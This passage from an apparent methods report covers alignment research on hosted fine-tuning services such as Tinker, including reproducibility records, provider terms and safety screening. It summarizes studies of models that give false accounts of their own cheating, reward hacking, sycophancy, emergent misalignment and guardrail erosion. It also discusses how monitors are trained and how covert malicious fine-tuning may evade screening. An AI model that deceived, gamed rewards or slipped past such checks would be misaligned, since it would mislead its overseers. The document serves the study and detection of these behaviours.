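Two small tests catch most of these problems. Before any training, the adapter has no effect, so the researcher can send the same token IDs to both services and compare the trainers' log-probabilities. A large difference suggests that the base model or its number format differs. The researcher then runs one update on each service with the same saved batch and compares the log-probabilities again. Different starting values of A cause some difference here, so it helps to repeat the update with several seeds on each service. If the average change is still twice as large on one service, the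 two probably differ in α, the learning rate or the loss.

When a provider announces a model's retirement, the best use of the remaining time is to run a small version of the experiment on both the old model and its replacement. After the service removes the old model, that comparison requires another provider or a rented GPU.

### What a paper should record

The following records would let another group check the analysis, repeat the training as closely as possible, or work out why a repeat gave a different result.

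| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Provider, service tier, and start and end dates of each run | Links the run to changes in hardware or software |
| Exact model ID and Hugging Face revision | Identifies the base weights after retirement |
| Versions of the client software and training code | Defaults and interfaces change |
| Rank, layers, α if known, and adapter seed | Defines the adapter |
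| Loss formula, optimizer and all settings | Names alone are ambiguous |
| Chat template and a few examples as token IDs | Reveals differences in the prompts |
| Age of the weights that produced each rollout | Separates outdated rollouts from numerical mismatch |
| KL divergence between trainer and sampler during the run | Helps to explain a collapse |
| Results for every seed, including failed runs | Shows how often the finding occurs |
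| Adapters from before, during and after training | Lets others test the models themselves |
| Grader code, and the judge model's name and version | A retired judge can block a repeat too |
| Software used for the final evaluation | The hosted sampler and a local copy may differ |

For reinforcement learning, the group should also publish the rollouts as token IDs, with the sampler's log-probabilities and the advantages. The experiment priced earlier has 512 million tokens, which would take up about 4 GB at eight bytes each. Another group could then train on the same batches in the same order without sampling, which would cut the price on Qwen3-8B from $491 to $225. This tests whether the same data produces the same model, but new rollouts are needed to test whether the model would learn the behavior again without that data.

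## What published studies did with these services, and under what conditions of use

Alignment researchers have used Tinker to train a model that reports on its own misbehavior, to train monitors, and to reproduce emergent misalignment in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Some groups whose experiments merge adapters between training stages instead ran other software themselves. Thinking Machines Lab forbids deceptive and harmful uses of Tinker and makes no exception for research, although much alignment research trains models to deceive or cause harm.

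### Training a model to report on its own behavior

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used Tinker to train a rank-32 adapter on Qwen3.6-27B, testing whether training can make a model's accounts of its own actions more accurate. Models often give false accounts when asked what they did, including whether they cheated. The researchers added an observer role to the conversation, which answers questions about the assistant. Both roles use the same weights, but training rewards the observer only for answering correctly about the assistant.

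The first stage was supervised. For half the examples, the researchers sampled five answers to a prompt, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write questions and answers about them, and trained the observer to give the right answers after seeing only the prompt. For the other half, they gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to answer a question about the assistant's response without seeing the instruction.

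The second stage used reinforcement learning on two tasks. In the first, the observer estimated how likely the assistant was to behave in a certain way if someone edited the prompt, and its reward depended on the squared error. If it answered 70% and the assistant showed the behavior in 40% of samples, the squared error would be (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. In the second, the observer had to choose the correct description of the assistant's next response from several options, and the wrong options were based on other models' responses. Both stages also included distillation steps that kept the assistant close to the original model. All of this can run with Tinker's built-in losses.

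The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is chance).

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training without a separate observer role | 0.877 |
| Honesty training | 0.864 |
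| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle, a model that describes another's activations in words | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The last two models are larger than the observer and learned from the same examples, so their low scores suggest that sharing the assistant's weights helps. Results on individual tests are less certain than the averages. The reward hacking test has 40 transcripts, and if half of them are positive, an AUROC of 0.9 has a 95% margin of about ±0.1. The study also covers only one base model and includes no models trained to hide an objective.

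Reinforcement learning helped less than the supervised stage. It raised the observer's score from 0.719 to 0.823 when the observer reasoned before answering. This matched a GLM-5.3 monitor but was well below the 0.907 the observer scored when it answered immediately. The researchers suspect that a written percentage carries less information than the log-probabilities they used for immediate answers. During reinforcement learning, the average length of the observer's reasoning grew from 600 to 1,700 tokens. At November's Tinker rates for Qwen3.8-27B, a model of the same size, sampling and training on 1,000 such answers would cost about $6 at the shorter length and $16 at the longer one, excluding prompts.

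The training also made the assistant itself easier to monitor. Asking it directly gave an AUROC of 0.892 after training, up from 0.776. Activation oracles improved too, but that test needs activations, so it must have run outside Tinker.

MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, and Thinking Machines Lab supported the study's computing, so the study is better evidence of what Tinker can do than of what a paying group would attempt. Qwen3.6-27B was due to be removed from Tinker before the paper appeared in November, so anyone repeating the training there may already need a different base model.

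### Monitors and very large models

*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) also used Tinker for oversight, training models to judge whether another model is misbehaving. The supervised training computed the loss only on the monitor's verdict, a single token per example. The reinforcement learning used CISPO with a reward of 1 or 0. The adapters had rank 32, α = 32 and no dropout. This recipe needs none of the options that Tinker lacks.

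The learning rate affected the results enough that the researchers recommend tuning it. When training and testing in the same domain, they chose the rate that scored best on the test set from ControlArena, a collection of AI control settings. This probably makes the in-domain results look slightly better than they would on new data. Choosing the rate on a separate validation set would have avoided this.

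Tinker charges for every token the trainer processes, so training on one token of a transcript costs as much as training on a whole answer. One pass over 10,000 transcripts of 5,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens, would cost $22 on Qwen3-8B at November's rates, although only one token per transcript counts toward the loss.

Other groups used Tinker to test whether a result also holds in a very large open-weight model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B on Tinker with rank-32 adapters, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. It trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Alignment scores fell after the insecure-code training in all four model families, based on 240 answers per model. The weights of Qwen3.5-397B alone take 794 GB at two bytes each, which would fill ten H100s, so the researchers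 needed much less hardware of their own by using Tinker.

The comparison between secure and insecure code is sound because both versions of each model had the same training recipe. Comparing the GPT models with the Qwen models is harder because the effects of insecure code on Qwen2.5-32B depended on whether training updated an adapter or all the weights. The researchers describe OpenAI's method as full-weight fine-tuning.

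*Conditional misalignment* (2026) used Tinker to train DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code and then on harmless, helpful conversations, varying their number from 100 to about 43,000. The model gave fewer misaligned answers to the usual questions as the number of conversations increased. But when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, was about coding, the misalignment persisted even after training on about 43,000 conversations. The team had already found this pattern in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the DeepSeek run makes it less likely that something peculiar to OpenAI's models or training service caused it.

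*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) used only Tinker to train GPT-OSS-120B, with the same rank and learning rate for every number of training steps. On their own installation, the researchers tuned the LoRA settings for each model and step count. Differences between GPT-OSS-120B and the other models could therefore come partly from the tuning.

### An agent that does the training

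A training-loop API also suits automated agents, because an agent can write the loop and call the provider without managing GPUs. In *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 is given a task description, finds data, builds a training set, chooses the settings and calls Tinker to train Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.2-3B. Each run takes 10 to 30 minutes, after which the agent examines the errors and decides what to change.

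On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the agent made eleven attempts with the Llama model. Accuracy rose from 5.3% to 61.3% when the model learned the answer format, so much of the gain reflects how the benchmark reads answers and not what the model knows. Adding written reasoning to the training data raised it further, and the sixth attempt reached 72.6%. The remaining five did worse. Run one after another, eleven attempts would take between two and six hours of training time. (Tinker no longer offers Llama models, so nobody can repeat this search there.)

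An alignment group could use such an agent to try an experiment at several ranks and with many seeds. If the agent tries eleven recipes and keeps the one that produces the most misaligned answers, that recipe's score will overstate the effect, because part of the score is luck. The group should fix the evaluation questions in advance, train the selected recipe again with new seeds, and report those runs.

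### Studies that ran their own training software

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, since its weights aren't public. They trained Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B with Axolotl, an open-source training program. They chose the Qwen model and its LoRA settings to match earlier work on emergent misalignment. They ran the first training stage of each experiment with five seeds.

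The team suspected that narrow, bad training data disrupts a model's sense of who it is. To strengthen that sense, they trained each model to pick out its own news summary from 2,000 pairs in which the other summary was by Claude. This training lowered the average misalignment score of an already misaligned GPT-4.1 model from 0.49 to near the original model's 0.03, but training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge worked about as well. The summaries had a clearer advantage when models were trained on them before the bad data. On GPT-4.1, this was the only one of the four treatments that reduced all four measures of misalignment.

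A group could reproduce parts of this on Tinker, but the second stage would be different. Tagade and colleagues merged the first adapter into the base model before training a second one. Askin and colleagues did the same on single H100- or H200-class GPUs when they retrained misaligned models on good data. If s is the LoRA scaling factor, the final weights are

W + sB₁A₁ + sB₂A₂

If the first adapter is merged into the model, the second stage leaves B₁ and A₁ unchanged, and the two updates together can have rank up to 64. Tinker has no documented way to load a merged model, so a second stage there normally continues training the same B and A. The total update then has rank at most 32, and the second stage can overwrite what the first learned. *Conditional misalignment* presumably trained its DeepSeek model this way.

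Weight decay, which Tagade and colleagues used, also acts differently in the two designs. It pulls the adapter's weights toward zero, which leads back to the misaligned model if the adapter is fresh and to the original model if it is continued. If one group trained a fresh adapter and another continued the first one, they could therefore disagree about whether good data removes misalignment or only covers it up.

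*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw such as sycophancy or reward hacking. The researchers used five seeds for each model of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but only one for each 70-billion-parameter model because they lacked the computing power for more.

A hosted service might have helped here. Training each reward-hacking model of this size took ten passes over about 1,000 examples. At 500 tokens per example, that is 5 million tokens, or $21 at Tinker's November rate for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen. If the price rose in proportion to size, four more seeds at 70 billion parameters would cost about $210. The recipe uses a dropout of 0.05, which Tinker doesn't offer, but running a slightly different recipe with five seeds would probably be more useful than running the exact recipe with one.

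### Failures that papers don't report

These studies can't show how often projects on hosted services fail, because failed attempts may go unreported. A group that finds its loss function doesn't fit the interface may rent a GPU and never mention the service in its paper, or it may drop the project.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is a rare account of a failed attempt, though it does not attribute the failure to the training service. The researchers could not get a high rate of reward hacking from any reinforcement learning run they could feasibly study. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that weak tests missed. The researchers switched to fine-tuning Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models on examples of exploits. For a similar project on Tinker, their experience suggests running a small pilot before paying for a full reinforcement learning run.

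Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* explains that the organization got early access in exchange for bug reports and permission to use its name in the launch announcement, so the names of early users aren't evidence of results.

The studies above that name a hosted trainer for open-weight models all used Tinker. This may have more to do with timing than quality, since most appeared between April and June 2026, and Fireworks' Training API became generally available only around September.

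### What Thinking Machines allows

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026, forbid any use of the service or of customer content that is "fraudulent, false, deceptive, or defamatory". They also forbid uses that promote harm against people or that the company, in its sole discretion, considers harmful or objectionable.

It isn't clear whether this covers a model that a researcher has trained to lie, and the company decides whether it does. The research arguably deceives nobody, since the researcher knows what the model is and tells the readers. But the policy also applies to customer content, including the training data and the model's outputs, which are deliberately deceptive.

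In practice, Thinking Machines seems to welcome safety research that involves training on harmful data. Its safety grants cover such projects, and several published studies trained misaligned models on Tinker. But grantees must also follow the ordinary service terms, so a grant doesn't automatically exempt them from the policy. A group that plans to train on harmful data should describe the project to the company and get its agreement in writing.

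A dispute with the company could seriously disrupt a study in progress. The company can suspend an account immediately if it sees a violation, and the customer remains responsible for any charges during the suspension. Departing customers normally have 30 days to download their data and weights, but not if the company terminates the agreement because they broke the rules. Downloading adapters throughout the project is a simple precaution.

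Customers keep the rights to their datasets, and Thinking Machines Lab claims no ownership of the changes they make to its own models. But these terms don't let customers download the weights of those models unless the company agrees in writing. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, from July 2026, covers its own model weights and modified versions of them, and takes precedence over the terms if the two conflict. Researchers who train an Inkling model therefore need to read both documents.

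Some other clauses could affect what researchers publish:

| Clause | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| No use of the service for benchmarking or competitive analysis of it | A paper comparing Tinker's speed or numerical accuracy with a rival's may need permission |
| No use of the company's trade names in a publication without written consent | Read literally, this could cover a methods section |
| The services count as confidential information unless the details are already public | Unpublished technical details from support staff may have to stay out of the paper |
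| The company can change or remove features at any time without notice | A script may stop working during a study |
| Liability is usually limited to the past year's fees, or $100 if that is more | A group can't expect compensation for months of lost work |

Because of the clause on trade names, paying for Tinker does not completely avoid the approval question raised by the grants. Many papers name Tinker in their methods, though, and the company is unlikely to object to a plain statement of which trainer someone used. The benchmarking clause is a bigger problem, because other researchers need an independent measurement of the trainer-sampler mismatch.

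### Screening and its cost to safety research

OpenAI runs safety evaluations on the models that customers fine-tune, and these blocked part of a study by Tagade and colleagues, who wanted to test whether damaging a model's sense of identity makes emergent misalignment worse. They trained models on the same pairs of news summaries but assigned the correct answers at random, so that a model could no longer learn which summary was its own. They did this either before or after training on bad data. The evaluations rejected every GPT-4.1 model that had gone through both stages.

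Tagade and colleagues could measure the effect only on Qwen and Seed-OSS, where misalignment increased. They treat OpenAI's rejections as qualitative evidence that the rejected GPT-4.1 models had become severely misaligned. This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI had approved the GPT-4.1 model with an average misalignment score of 0.49, and a rejection doesn't show how much worse the others were.

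Partial screening could damage the evidence more than a complete block would, because it might go unnoticed. If five seeds gave misalignment rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the average would be 30%. If the provider blocked the two worst models and the researchers averaged the rest, they would get 20%. Papers that use a screened service should report how many models the provider rejected in each condition.

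Providers have good reason to screen customers, because even brief training can weaken a model's safeguards, and a hosted service lets customers do this to models that would otherwise need a rack of GPUs. People who are turned away can still download open weights, but to train the largest models they have to find the hardware themselves. Screening therefore prevents the most misuse with very large models, which are also the hardest for safety researchers to train elsewhere.

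Filtering the training data would miss much of the danger. One of the datasets that misaligned GPT-4.1 consists of unpopular tastes in art, and the randomly labeled summaries contain nothing offensive. In reinforcement learning, a provider that can't see the grader may struggle to tell a researcher who rewards cheating from an engineer whose tests are poor. Redwood Research considers it unclear whether anyone can prevent or detect covert malicious fine-tuning through such an interface.

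Testing the finished model is more direct, but it can also miss bad behavior. After enough harmless training, the DeepSeek model in *Conditional misalignment* gave fewer bad answers to standard questions but still misbehaved with a coding prompt. A provider that tested it with only the standard questions might have approved it.

Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to review customers' use and content, by machine or by hand, but does not promise to do so. Its terms do not describe any safety test that a model must pass before the customer can download it. Researchers therefore have more freedom than with GPT-4.1, but less certainty about what the company will accept.

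Providers would do better to approve projects in advance, based on a description. If a model then failed a safety test, the provider could refuse to deploy it publicly but still give the researchers its scores. Tagade and colleagues could then have reported a GPT-4.1 result without OpenAI having to release the model.

### Private data and university approval

Thinking Machines promises not to train on customers' content or share it with others so that they can improve their own technology. But its terms say it may use data about how customers use the service, such as diagnostic information, for any lawful purpose.

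Customers may not upload legally protected data, including health and financial information and information about children under 13. Invented medical questions with bad answers are probably acceptable under this rule, because they describe no real patient. The introspection study, however, took some of its prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real people's chats with AI systems, which can include details about someone's health or money. Researchers should remove those details before training, even if the dataset is already public.

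Under European law, Thinking Machines acts as a processor of personal data on the customer's instructions. The research group or its university remains the controller, so it must have a legal basis for collecting the data and sending it to the company.

A university may have stricter rules than the provider. According to Stanford's RCpedia guidance from 2025, the university had not approved Together AI or Tinker for its data. SiliconANGLE (2025) had named Stanford researchers among Tinker's first users. Their use doesn't necessarily conflict with the guidance, because many experiments use only public datasets or model-generated text. But a student who wants to fine-tune on interviews or clinical notes would need an approved service or a machine inside the university.

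A person who signs up for Tinker on behalf of an organization declares that they have the authority to bind it, which a doctoral student usually doesn't have. The customer also agrees to cover the company's legal costs if the customer's use of Tinker leads to a claim, which public universities often can't promise. An enterprise agreement overrides the standard terms, so a university can negotiate this clause, the publication rules and permission to use harmful training data at the same time. Negotiations can take months, so if a group needs such an agreement, it helps to start before writing the training code.
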